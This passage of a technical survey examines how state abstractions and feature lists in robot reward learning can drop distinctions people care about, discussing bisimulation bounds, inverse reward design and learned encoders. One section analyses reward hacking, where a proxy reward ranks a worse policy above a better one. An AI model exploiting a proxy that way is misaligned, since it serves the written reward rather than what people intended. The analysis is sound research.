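Every level of the hierarchy depends on the reward. The model level uses it directly, and the others use values calculated from it. The bottom three levels also depend on optimal behaviour, so in general someone has to solve the task before knowing which states to merge. Walsh and colleagues call the time this takes "admittedly daunting". They justify it by reusing the result on later tasks, but in reward learning the reward isn't known to begin with.

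Testing φ against the learned reward is still circular. A reward learned on φ is the same for all states in a cell, so φ always passes the reward condition. If the coffee arm's φ omits the person, the learned reward can't depend on the person, so the person will appear to make no difference.

Without a reward, the procedure for finding bisimulations gives no guidance about which states to keep separate. If every reward is zero, all states start in one group and nothing ever splits them. An engineer might instead want an abstraction that is safe for every possible reward, but only one that merges no states qualifies. If φ merges two different states s₁ and s₂, it cannot express the reward that is 1 at s₁ and 0 everywhere else. Merging states does have a benefit, however. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) observe that coarser abstractions reduce the error from estimating with limited data.

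A practical abstraction therefore has to be safe for some rewards and not others. Walsh and colleagues, for example, solve several sample tasks and keep every feature that at least one task needs. They warn that the result may be inadequate if there are few samples or the new task is rare. If no sample task involves a person near the arm, their method could drop the person's position.

In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) look for features that have no effect on good behaviour in one solved domain, then ignore them in similar domains. They remark that a human must usually supply the abstraction. In reward learning, human demonstrations could replace the solved domain, but a feature can seem irrelevant because the demonstrator wasn't attending to it or because it never varied.

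A designer can also fix a family of candidate rewards. If the family contains every weighted sum of a list of features, two states are safe to merge under all of those rewards if and only if their feature values are identical. Whether the merge is safe then depends on whether the list contains what people care about.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact bisimulation is often too strict to be useful. When Rosas (2026) applied it to three small benchmark tasks in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, it merged no states. In a maze, for instance, two squares rarely offer exactly the same prospects for every action. Approximate tests allow small differences, and some neural encoders are trained to learn representations based on approximate bisimulation.

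Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, states the general form of the guarantee. If merged states differ by at most ε in a suitable quantity, the best policy on the merged states loses at most ε times a constant, so the guarantee is useful only if the constant is small enough.

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives an explicit bound. An expert who already knows the task's reward designs a more informative one on merged states, and an agent then trains on it in the original world. Suppose that merged states have rewards within ε of each other for every action, and similar chances of reaching each cell. The theorem also requires that transitions barely change if each move into a cell lands on its members uniformly at random. A policy that is optimal for the designed reward then loses, under the original reward, at most

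2ε / (1 − γ)² + a term for transition error.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and there is no transition error. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 10 and the bound allows a loss of 2. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100 but the bound allows a loss of 200, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss.

If transitions match exactly, a direct argument gives a better bound. Replacing each state's reward with its cell's average changes the reward by at most ε per step, so it changes any policy's total by at most ε / (1 − γ). The averaged reward can overstate one policy's total by that much and understate another's by the same amount, so the policy it ranks best can be at most 2ε / (1 − γ) worse than the true best. With ε = 0.01, that allows a loss of 0.2 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 2 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. The failure of Devidze's bound at γ = 0.99 therefore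 doesn't show that the merge does much harm.

In both bounds, ε depends on the true reward. Under the delivery reward, merging the scene where the person is near with the one where the person is far gives ε = 0. But if the true reward subtracts 0.5 for each step spent passing close to the person, ε is at least 0.5, and even the better bound allows a loss of 10 out of 10 at γ = 0.9. An engineer who has only the delivery reward would calculate that merging the scenes is guaranteed to cause no loss.

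Rosas adds a rule for deciding how much detail to keep during learning. He shows that the error in an estimate of the optimal values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

Learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ. Extra detail helps little while the learning error is larger. Once the learning error falls to the level of the abstraction error, the agent moves to a finer description. The method builds these descriptions with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compressing information for a given loss of accuracy. Its merges are soft, meaning a state can belong to several cells with different probabilities.

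In the three benchmarks, this method reached optimal performance while retaining the equivalent of about 32%, 16% and 13% of the state-action pairs. Part of the reduction came from compressing actions as well as states. Rosas explains that exact bisimulation preserves all information about value, while the adaptive method tolerates errors that don't affect the best policy. But abstraction error again depends on differences in reward and in where actions lead. With the delivery reward, this error stays at zero for the near and far scenes, so the rule never requires a description that separates them.

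### Longer skills allow coarser merges

Which merges are safe also depends on what counts as an action. In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) replace single actions with multi-step skills, such as driving to the next junction. Two situations can merge if the same skills are available in both and each skill has the same expected total reward and the same discounted chances of ending in each cell. The planner can then ignore details that the skills handle. Huang and colleagues prove that when longer skills are built by chaining shorter ones, the coarsest safe merge stays the same or becomes coarser.

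They tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with skills of 5 to 20 steps. With plenty of information in the abstract state, planning succeeded about equally often at every skill length. As they restricted the information, planning with the shortest skills failed first. With 20-step skills, a 56-bit abstract state predicted the robot's position better than a 121-bit state did with 5-step skills (R² of 0.98 against 0.90). For the same number of bits, longer skills also led the encoder to keep less information about joint angles and speeds.

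That description is sensible for reaching a place in a maze, but a reward computed from it would struggle to penalise jerky movement. The encoder never sees the current goal, so one abstraction serves every goal used in training, but it isn't guaranteed to work for a new kind of reward. On the coffee robot, a planner with a skill for carrying the cup across the table could leave out the person's position if only delivery counts. If safety counts and the skill doesn't steer around people by itself, the skill's expected reward depends on where the person is, so the planner has to keep that information.

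### Proxies that blur distinctions without reversing them

Merging states might be harmless if it only turns preferences between policies into ties. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when this is possible in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it never reverses a preference, keeps all existing ties and turns at least one preference into a tie.

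Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning more rooms is then always better than cleaning fewer, so the proxy scores some unequal outcomes the same but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone (3) is better than cleaning the other two rooms (2.5), while the proxy scores the two rooms higher.

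Leaving rooms out can also be safe. If all three rooms are worth 1, a proxy that omits only the kitchen doesn't reverse any of the true rankings, though it isn't strictly a simplification because it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, it does reverse a ranking, because it places cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, omissions are safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any one room the proxy includes.

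These cases are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. In the example with rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2, cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Cleaning the whole house with probability 40%, and doing nothing otherwise, earns a true reward of 1.8 and a proxy reward of 1.2 on average, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The room example shows the idea of the proof for policies that can choose a whole plan by coin toss. Under either reward, any policy is worth the same as some mixture of the best and worst policies. If the two rewards imply different mixtures for the same policy, they rank that policy and any mixture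 between those two in opposite orders. The proof is longer for policies that depend only on the current state, but the result is the same.

Limiting the policies to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones doesn't help, because these sets still allow small random variations. With a finite set of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, as long as at least two of them visit states and actions at different rates. A simplification doesn't always exist, but one does if there are at least two policies and the true reward ranks them without ties. Even then, designers can't freely choose which policies to tie. Skalse and colleagues analyse a world with two states and two actions, where giving any three of the four deterministic policies equal value gives the fourth the same value.

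A merge that turns a difference into a tie rarely stays harmless once the reward also depends on something else, such as the length of the coffee arm's path.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal between two policies even if the loss is tiny or training would never produce either policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking in practice. They suggest ignoring small losses, or weighting reversals by how likely they are to come up in training.

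*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, a merge is acceptable if the newly trained coffee arm does at least as well as the reference. The comparison still depends on the true reward, but people may be able to make it by watching both arms work, without writing that reward down.

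## What happens when people write the list of features?

A feature list is the most readable kind of state abstraction. But engineers usually write it before the robot is deployed, and the people the robot works for may care about something the list omits. Robotics researchers have studied what a learning algorithm does with feedback about a missing feature, and they have developed several ways to detect the omission or add the feature.

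### A correction about something that isn't on the list

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. With a fixed feature list, only the weights are left to learn. Bobu and colleagues describe the usual way to learn from a push. The robot follows a planned path, a person pushes the arm, and the algorithm works out how the whole path would look if it bent in the direction of the push. It then compares the total feature values Φ of the two paths and updates the weights:

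w_new = w_old − α · (Φ(pushed) − Φ(planned)).

Here the features are costs, and α sets the step size. If the push reduced the arm's total distance from the table, the weight on that distance goes up and the next plan keeps the arm closer to the table.

The rule assumes that every push concerns a listed feature. In one example, the list contains only distance from the table, and a person turns the cup to keep it upright. Turning the cup also shifts the hand a little, so the algorithm changes the weight on distance from the table. Each new correction changes that weight again, and the arm follows an oscillating path and never learns to hold the cup upright.

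Bobu and colleagues measured the size of these accidental changes by asking twelve people to correct a robot arm that recorded their pushes but did not learn from them. When people tried to correct a feature that wasn't on the list, their pushes also changed the listed features enough to cause significant unintended learning. This is a form of omitted-variable bias, and it can start with a single push.

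### Treating a written reward as evidence

Weights can also be wrong because a designer wrote them with only some situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat a handwritten reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it.

In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that travels to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it optimizes her reward exactly as written and the shortest route crosses the lava, it will drive into the lava.

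Inverse reward design starts from a model of how Alice chose her weights. Suppose her true weights are w*, and she writes the proxy weights w̃ while thinking of a training environment M. The model is

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

where ξ is a path the robot would take in M if it followed w̃. Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she likes in the environment she has in mind.

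The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w* from w̃. Since M has no lava, every path through it has a lava count of zero, so the true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Alice would have been equally likely to write the same reward whether lava was worth −100 or +100. Her reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about that weight, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

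Finally, the robot plans cautiously. It samples possible weight vectors and scores each map square by the lowest reward any of them gives it. Suppose the sampled weights on lava are −8, 0 and +5, while the weight on dirt is close to 0.1 in every sample. A lava square scores −8 and a dirt square about 0.1, so the robot goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. When φ had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, the method reliably kept the robot out of the lava. However, the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a giant pot of gold.

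### When lava and safe ground share a description

In that test, φ already had an indicator for lava, although Alice hadn't considered its weight. Suppose instead that the list has indicators only for dirt, grass and target, and that lava registers as dirt. Then φ(lava) = φ(dirt), and every sampled weight vector gives lava and dirt the same reward. The lowest score for lava is also about 0.1, so the robot takes the short route across it. More caution doesn't help, because it only changes how the robot handles uncertainty about the weights. Inverse reward design can handle a listed feature whose weight is uncertain, but not a feature missing from the list.

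A second sensor can sometimes distinguish the two. In another grid test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other. Neither sensor had a category for lava, but they had always agreed in training, so the combination of grass and target was new. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a more realistic test without terrain indicators. Each square had 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, so lava looked different from safe ground, but no single number indicated it. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Inverse reward design still avoided the lava. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used its output. The classifier was fairly likely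 to label at least one lava square as a target. Both the literal robot and inverse reward design did worse in this version. The paper attributes inverse reward design's decline to a harder inference problem, because the method had to reason about terrain that the classifier had already processed.

A description can also distinguish lava from other terrain and still be of little use. According to the paper, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no reward in the robot's range would come close to the true one. Three weights can't in general match four separate rewards for dirt, grass, target and lava. The problem here is that g is limited to weighted sums, and a more flexible g would fix it.

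### Noticing that nothing on the list fits

Bobu and colleagues try to detect an omitted feature by measuring how poorly the listed features explain what people do. They estimate β, the reliability parameter in the standard model of demonstrations, together with the feature weights, whereas engineers usually fix β in advance. If a demonstration looks close to random under every possible set of weights, they estimate a low β, which suggests that the person was pursuing something the list lacks.

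In a test of this, twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a cup. The list had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the list did not include, the estimates spread evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

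Two further tests produced errors in opposite directions. In one, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but the starting position was different, so some of their paths also stayed far from the laptop. From one of these paths, the algorithm wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Such mistakes become more likely as the list grows, because the listed features can then imitate a missing one in more ways.

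In the other test, people kept the cup close to the table, and distance from the table was a listed feature. The formula added up that distance at every point on the path, so the best path dropped to the table immediately. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration could look poorly explained even though no feature was missing from the list. All twelve demonstrations together identified the right feature. More generally, the method can't distinguish a gap in the list from a wrong model of how people move.

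For pushes, the estimate has to be fast enough to use while the arm is moving. Bobu and colleagues use

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. A twist that happens to lower the cup slightly takes far more effort than necessary, so β̂ is low. The algorithm then shrinks its weight update according to how likely it is that the listed features explain the push.

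In a study with another twelve participants, people corrected the cup's height or its angle, and the list sometimes lacked the feature they were correcting. When the feature was missing, the new method left the arm significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the standard update did. When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method but didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task, which fits a method that avoids learning the wrong thing but can't learn the missing feature.

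Somebody still has to decide what the robot does when β̂ is low. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification or, in some assistive settings, discard the correction. Discarding it protects the weights, but also lets whoever wrote the list determine which corrections count. If distance to the person isn't on the list, the robot would ignore the corrections of a person who keeps pushing the cup away from their body.

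### Teaching a new feature by hand

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot responds to the warning by asking the person for feature traces when β̂ falls below a threshold. To give one, the person moves the robot's arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, they start with the robot's hand above it and move the hand outwards until they are comfortable with the distance.

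Each trace gives many comparisons, because the feature should be stronger at any earlier point than at any later one. A trace with 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. The algorithm also treats all starting points as equally strong and all end points as equally weak, which puts different traces on a common scale. Ten traces of average length give 7,500 comparisons in total. A small neural network learns the feature from them with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to single states instead of whole paths. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to set the weight.

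The paper compares building rewards from feature traces with learning a reward directly from demonstrations, using the raw state and the known features. In each of three tasks, one feature was missing from the list. The rewards built from feature traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states. One likely reason is that good demonstrations rarely visit bad states, while a trace can start in a place a careful demonstrator would avoid, such as above the laptop.

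Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and the resulting rewards still beat those learned from expert demonstrations. However, eleven of the twelve were men, and all had technical backgrounds. The researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify the missing feature themselves. The researchers also expect that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to demonstrate. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends the approach to a setting where the person teaches every feature separately before showing how to combine them.

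The person can only teach distinctions already present in the robot's raw state. Here, that state was 27 numbers giving the positions of the robot's joints and the objects, and the rotation of the hand. No trace could teach the robot to treat a full cup differently from an empty one, because both produce the same 27 numbers. Training on positions and rotations together was also difficult because of accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of the two. Someone therefore had to know what kind of feature was missing before the person could teach it.

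### Moving the object instead of the arm

Feature traces can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose letting people edit the scene instead. The same robot motion replays while the person moves objects in extended reality, a virtual version of the scene, until the motion becomes acceptable. If they move only the laptop, the arm's path and the cup stay the same, so neither can explain the change.

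Ngui and colleagues tested this on a laptop with a harmless cup beside it. When they made traces by moving the robot, every model they tried learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned a feature close to the true one. This model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the hand right. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* could not connect the feature to the laptop. Two models with learned relations between objects marked too wide an area as dangerous.

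Another test concerned a preference that depends on more than position: keep away from the laptop when carrying an open cup, but not when carrying a closed one. The older network learned the same feature for both cups because its input did not record whether a cup was open. The new models received this as an extra bit, and the two that learned relations for themselves had almost no error on the closed cup. (The traces in this test came from moving the robot, with additional traces to show that the closed cup didn't matter.)

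Ngui and colleagues had to specify the types and attributes of objects by hand, including whether something was open, fragile or hot. A person can show that the laptop matters by editing the scene, but can't add an attribute that the description lacks. The researchers also made all the traces themselves, so it is unknown how well other people would make them or when they would choose to move an object instead of the arm.

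### Letting a language model propose the features

A language model can suggest features that an engineer forgot. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* describes earlier work on language-guided abstraction, which uses a language model to decide which parts of a scene to include in a robot's state. That work trained robots to imitate people, so it did not produce a reward that could explain their behaviour. The newer method, ALGAE, adds reward learning and repeats four steps:

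1. It finds the best path under the current reward and pairs it with a human demonstration.
2. It prompts GPT-4o for the single feature that best explains why the demonstration was better.
3. It prompts the model for code that computes this feature, then adds the feature to the list.
4. It fits new weights to the demonstrations and checks whether the robot's best path now resembles them.

The contrast between the two paths gives the language model a specific difference to explain. Without that contrast, the model tends to suggest many irrelevant features, such as the robot's distance from every object in the room.

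The results varied with the missing feature. On a simulated coffee arm with new goal positions, ALGAE scored 0.90 when the missing feature was the laptop, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. A language model that wrote both features and weights without seeing demonstrations scored 0.63, and learning from the full state scored 0.40, about the same as choosing paths at random. When the missing feature was distance to the person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and the language model alone scored 0.67. Both scored 0.53 when the person moved to a new position.

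In the experiments, the fourth step also relied on information that a real robot would lack, because the test for when to stop compared the two paths using the true features, including the missing ones. In practice, a person would have to watch the robot and judge whether its behaviour was right, which brings back the problem of noticing that something is missing.

ALGAE moves much of the choice of φ from the engineer to the language model, and the paper acknowledges that it works only when the model's assumptions match the behaviour people want. Unusual preferences are therefore harder to capture. Someone might keep the cup away from a particular chair because a cat sleeps there, but the model may attribute the detour to something more common. The researchers who write the prompts also make part of the choice. For the coffee arm, they asked for a feature based on visible objects that code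 could compute from the robot's position, which excludes anything that depends on a sound or a past event.

### Finding features that people neglected to teach

A complete list of features doesn't guarantee good teaching, because people can't attend to every feature at once. Two studies from 2026 address the features that people's teaching leaves underspecified. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues look for these features by measuring how much people's demonstrations vary. For example, a person's distance from a laptop should vary less across demonstrations when they are being careful about it than when they aren't paying attention to it.

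Features have different natural ranges, so raw variance means little on its own. Merker and colleagues simulate a demonstrator for each possible subset of the features and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator pursues it and when they don't. The robot then calculates which set of neglected features would best explain the variances in the real demonstrations. The number of possible sets grows from 16 with four features to 256 with eight, so the method first uses a language model to remove features that seem irrelevant.

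High variance can also mean that the person doesn't care about a feature, so the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The algorithm then learns about that feature mostly from the new demonstrations and about the other features mostly from the old ones. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features, though the size of the advantage depended on which features were missing.

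Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which twelve participants each taught a real robot arm under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation. In another, it first showed the path it would take, and in the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants knew that all four features mattered, and the named feature was always the right one. On a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible rewards, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 with no explanation and by 0.016 after people watched the robot's path.

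Most of this advantage came from how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. It applied a special weighting only to demonstrations given after an explanation, because only the explanation gave grounds for assuming what people were focusing on. Without this weighting, those demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When all three conditions received the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant.

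The explanation changed what people did. Most said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas people who watched the robot's path often misjudged what was wrong with it. But people given the explanation disagreed about what the request meant. Some brought the arm nearer to the laptop to demonstrate a safe working distance, while others kept it as far away as possible. Explanations didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve preferred them.

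### Asking about the neglected features

In the second study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with pairwise comparisons, which take less effort. A standard method estimates the weights from the demonstrations, then chooses the comparison whose answer should be most informative given those estimates. If the demonstrations didn't account for the person, the method starts with a misleading estimate of that weight and uses its first questions to correct it.

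The study's remedy is an informed prior, which adjusts the starting estimate separately for three groups of features. For features that people taught well, it keeps what the demonstrations showed. For neglected features, it replaces the old estimate with one that treats every weight as equally plausible. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, it starts the weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual rule for choosing questions selects pairs of paths that differ in those features. The robot can also add an explanation in which it asks the person to concentrate on them.

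The simulations used two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a pointed utensil near a stove, and covered 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain over the standard method was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The average gain was much smaller, at 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

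When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations improved the reward over the first few questions and then made it worse. If people think only about distance to the person, their answers give no information about how to balance that distance against the laptop or the tilt of the cup. The method also limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on distance to the person grows, the others shrink.

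The user study tested the informed prior and the explanations, separately and together, with twelve people. Each person answered ten questions per task, for two tasks, under each of the four conditions. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and the combination worked better than their separate effects would suggest. People found the questions easier with explanations, and their reported workload fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100. They didn't significantly prefer explanations overall, and some disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

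This study tested the robot's questions but not its ability to classify features. A simulated demonstrator provided the initial teaching, and the researchers told the robot which features were well taught, neglected or irrelevant. If the robot had mistaken a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it would have discarded useful information and needed more questions to recover it.

### Both methods need a list to start from

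Both studies by Merker and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied a list of candidate features. If distance to the person isn't on the list, the robot can't calculate how much that distance varied between demonstrations or name it in an explanation.

Comparisons don't reveal the missing feature either. If two paths differ only in how close they pass to the person, the robot calculates that it would learn nothing from asking which is better, so a robot that chooses the most informative question has no reason to ask. A test like that of Bobu and colleagues might detect that people's answers to other questions look strangely random, but somebody would still have to supply the feature.

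A candidate feature can also be dropped before people give any input. In both studies, Merker and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each feature was one that "a typical human would consider necessary" for the task, and instructed it to answer no if the effect was unclear. The first method drops rejected features. The second starts their weights near zero, so people's comparisons can still raise them. But when the robot adds an explanation, the algorithm assumes that people ignored every feature the explanation didn't name, and their answers can no longer raise a rejected feature's weight.

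Even a feature with the right name and a well-taught weight may not measure what people mean by it. In a final demonstration, Merker and colleagues had a real robot arm carry a knife around a kitchen. The stove feature measured the distance from the robot's hand to the centre of the cooktop. Because a stove is large, the hand could pass close to its edge while the recorded distance was still considerable.

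## Who decides the distinctions when a network learns the representation?

When a network learns the representation, the designer chooses the training data and objective, but nobody specifies which features to keep. Whether two situations get the same description depends on whether telling them apart helps with that objective on that data. The designer may not find out what the network has dropped until someone gives feedback that depends on it.

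### What training keeps in an encoder for control

One way to train an encoder for a robot's camera images is to have a network reconstruct each image from the encoder's output. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, object that such an encoder must also record clouds and architectural details, which fill much of what a self-driving car's cameras see. Their own method, deep bisimulation for control, trains the encoder on rewards and on what happens next. It takes pairs of situations i and j from the agent's experience and adjusts the encoder until the distance between their descriptions is close to

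|rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ · W(Pᵢ, Pⱼ),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards received, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the predicted distributions over the next description, and W measures how far apart those distributions are. Situations with equal rewards and equal prospects therefore get the same description, which is an approximate form of bisimulation.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway. At each step, the reward was the car's progress in metres, minus 0.0001 times the impulse of any collision in newton-seconds, minus a penalty for steering. With the new encoder, the car drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 metres for the same learning algorithm without a separately trained representation. The encoder gave similar descriptions to scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. Zhang and colleagues call these differences between obstacles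 task-irrelevant.

This reward depends on the force of a collision and not on what the car hits, but most people would rather hit a wall than a car with passengers in it. The reward also penalises collisions very lightly. An impulse of 10,000 newton-seconds, enough to stop a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 24 km/h, reduces the reward by only as much as losing one metre of progress. If people rated the car's crashes and engineers fitted a new reward on the same encoder, the ratings could correct the size of the penalty, but they could not make it depend on the type of obstacle wherever the encoder does not distinguish the types.

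Zhang and colleagues prove that an encoder that matches the bisimulation distances exactly keeps every factor that influences the original reward, directly or through later states. It therefore works for any new reward that depends only on those factors. An encoder trained for walking should also work for running, but not for picking up objects, because objects have no effect on a walking reward. In experiments, a frozen encoder from a walking task supported learning to stand and to run. The circularity described earlier applies here too, because the first reward has to involve every factor that later rewards will depend on.

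Training on dynamics alone removes the dependence on a first reward but can fail completely. Suppose training adjusts φ so that a model can predict the next description from the current description and the action. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that φ(x) = 0 for every x solves this perfectly, because the model then only has to predict zero. This puts all situations in one cell, so every reward built on the encoder is constant.

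Their remedy trains the encoder on two other tasks: working out which action led from one state to the next, and telling real consecutive states from mismatched ones. A constant description is useless for both. On a six-by-six grid that the agent saw only as images, an encoder trained this way, without any reward, let the agent learn as well as it would with expert-designed features. But an encoder trained on these tasks can also omit information that people need it to keep. Suppose a warning light comes on at random at each step, whatever the robot does, and the robot ignored it while collecting data. The light helps with neither task, so training does not push the encoder to represent it, even if people want the robot to stop whenever the light is on.

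### Keeping only what matters for control

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies empowerment, a reward-free objective that measures how much influence an agent has over its future. The agent picks one of many skills, each a different policy, and follows it. A second network then predicts the skill from the starting state and a later state. Empowerment is high when the agent has many skills that an observer could tell apart by their outcomes.

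The paper divides the state into three parts:

- features that the agent's actions affect, such as its own position
- features that actions can't affect but that change what actions do, such as wind
- features that do neither, such as the shape of a passing cloud.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that an agent can maximise empowerment without reacting to features of the last kind. Such features carry no information about which skill the agent chose, and reacting to them doesn't widen the range of outcomes it can reach. If the policy and the representation also contain no unnecessary information, the learned descriptions don't depend on these features. In experiments, the researchers added noise to the observations in a maze, a four-legged robot task and a simulated kitchen. The descriptions varied at least roughly 1,000 times more with the real state than with the noise, although the researchers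 had not explicitly penalised unnecessary information.

It is less certain what empowerment keeps. The method produces two descriptions of each state, one based on what the agent can do next and one based on how it could have got there. Suppose an agent walks up to a door that is locked half the time by chance. It reaches the locked door and the open door in the same ways, so the second description merges them, while the first keeps them apart. In some environments, even the two descriptions together miss features that matter for control. But Bastankhah and colleagues prove that one version of the method keeps all such features if they change deterministically and if, for any two outcomes, the agent can reach both from some starting point in a fixed number of steps.

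Under those conditions, the encoder supports every reward that depends only on control-relevant features. This guarantee is broader than that of deep bisimulation, which can drop a controllable feature if the original reward didn't involve it. But people also care about combinations of what a robot controls and what it doesn't. Suppose someone walks around near the coffee arm, and neither affects how the other moves. The person's position is then irrelevant to control, so the encoder can drop it. But the arm can still change how close the cup is to the person, and a reward for keeping the cup 30 centimetres away needs both positions.

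### One representation for every reward

A designer might hope to avoid choosing an objective by training one representation that works for all rewards. Forward-backward representation learning is a prominent attempt to do this. It uses the fact that an action's long-run value is an average of the rewards at the states and actions that follow, weighted by how often the policy visits them. If a robot had these visit frequencies for every policy, it could evaluate the policies under a new reward without further training.

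A table of all the frequencies would be enormous, so the method approximates each one, relative to how common the destination is in the data, by the product of two short vectors:

F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′).

Here (s, a) is the current state and action, (s′, a′) is a future state and action, z identifies a policy, and each vector has d numbers. When someone supplies a reward r, the method condenses it into

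z = average of r(s, a) · B(s, a)

and follows the policy that goes with that z.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that an exact version needs d at least as large as the number of state-action pairs. A grid of 100 squares with four actions would need 400 numbers, as many as it takes to write out the reward itself. In a continuous world, d would have to be infinite. With a smaller d, the error in the predicted optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. This fits the earlier point that an abstraction is safe for every possible reward only if it merges no states.

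The method compresses rewards as well as states. Since z is a weighted sum of reward values, a world with 1,000 state-action pairs and d = 50 has at least 950 independent changes to the reward that leave z the same. If a penalty for passing close to a person is one of them, adding it won't change the robot's behaviour. The robot is insensitive to that penalty because of the size of d and whatever training put into B, not because anyone chose it.

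Zheng and colleagues also found that the standard method may not converge, because the representation and the policy depend on each other. In a test world with three states and three actions, it still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler variant learns the visit frequencies of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data. In the same world, its errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. Across ten benchmark domains, it performed 24% better than the standard method on average.

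However, the variant improves on the data-collecting policy by only one step, so it may fall short of the best behaviour if that takes several steps to reach. It also gives the data more influence over the representation, because the d numbers now summarise where one particular policy went. The answer to the title's question is therefore fairly clear: a finite representation can be useful for many rewards, but it can't serve all of them in a continuous world, and the designer usually doesn't know which ones it serves badly.

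### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

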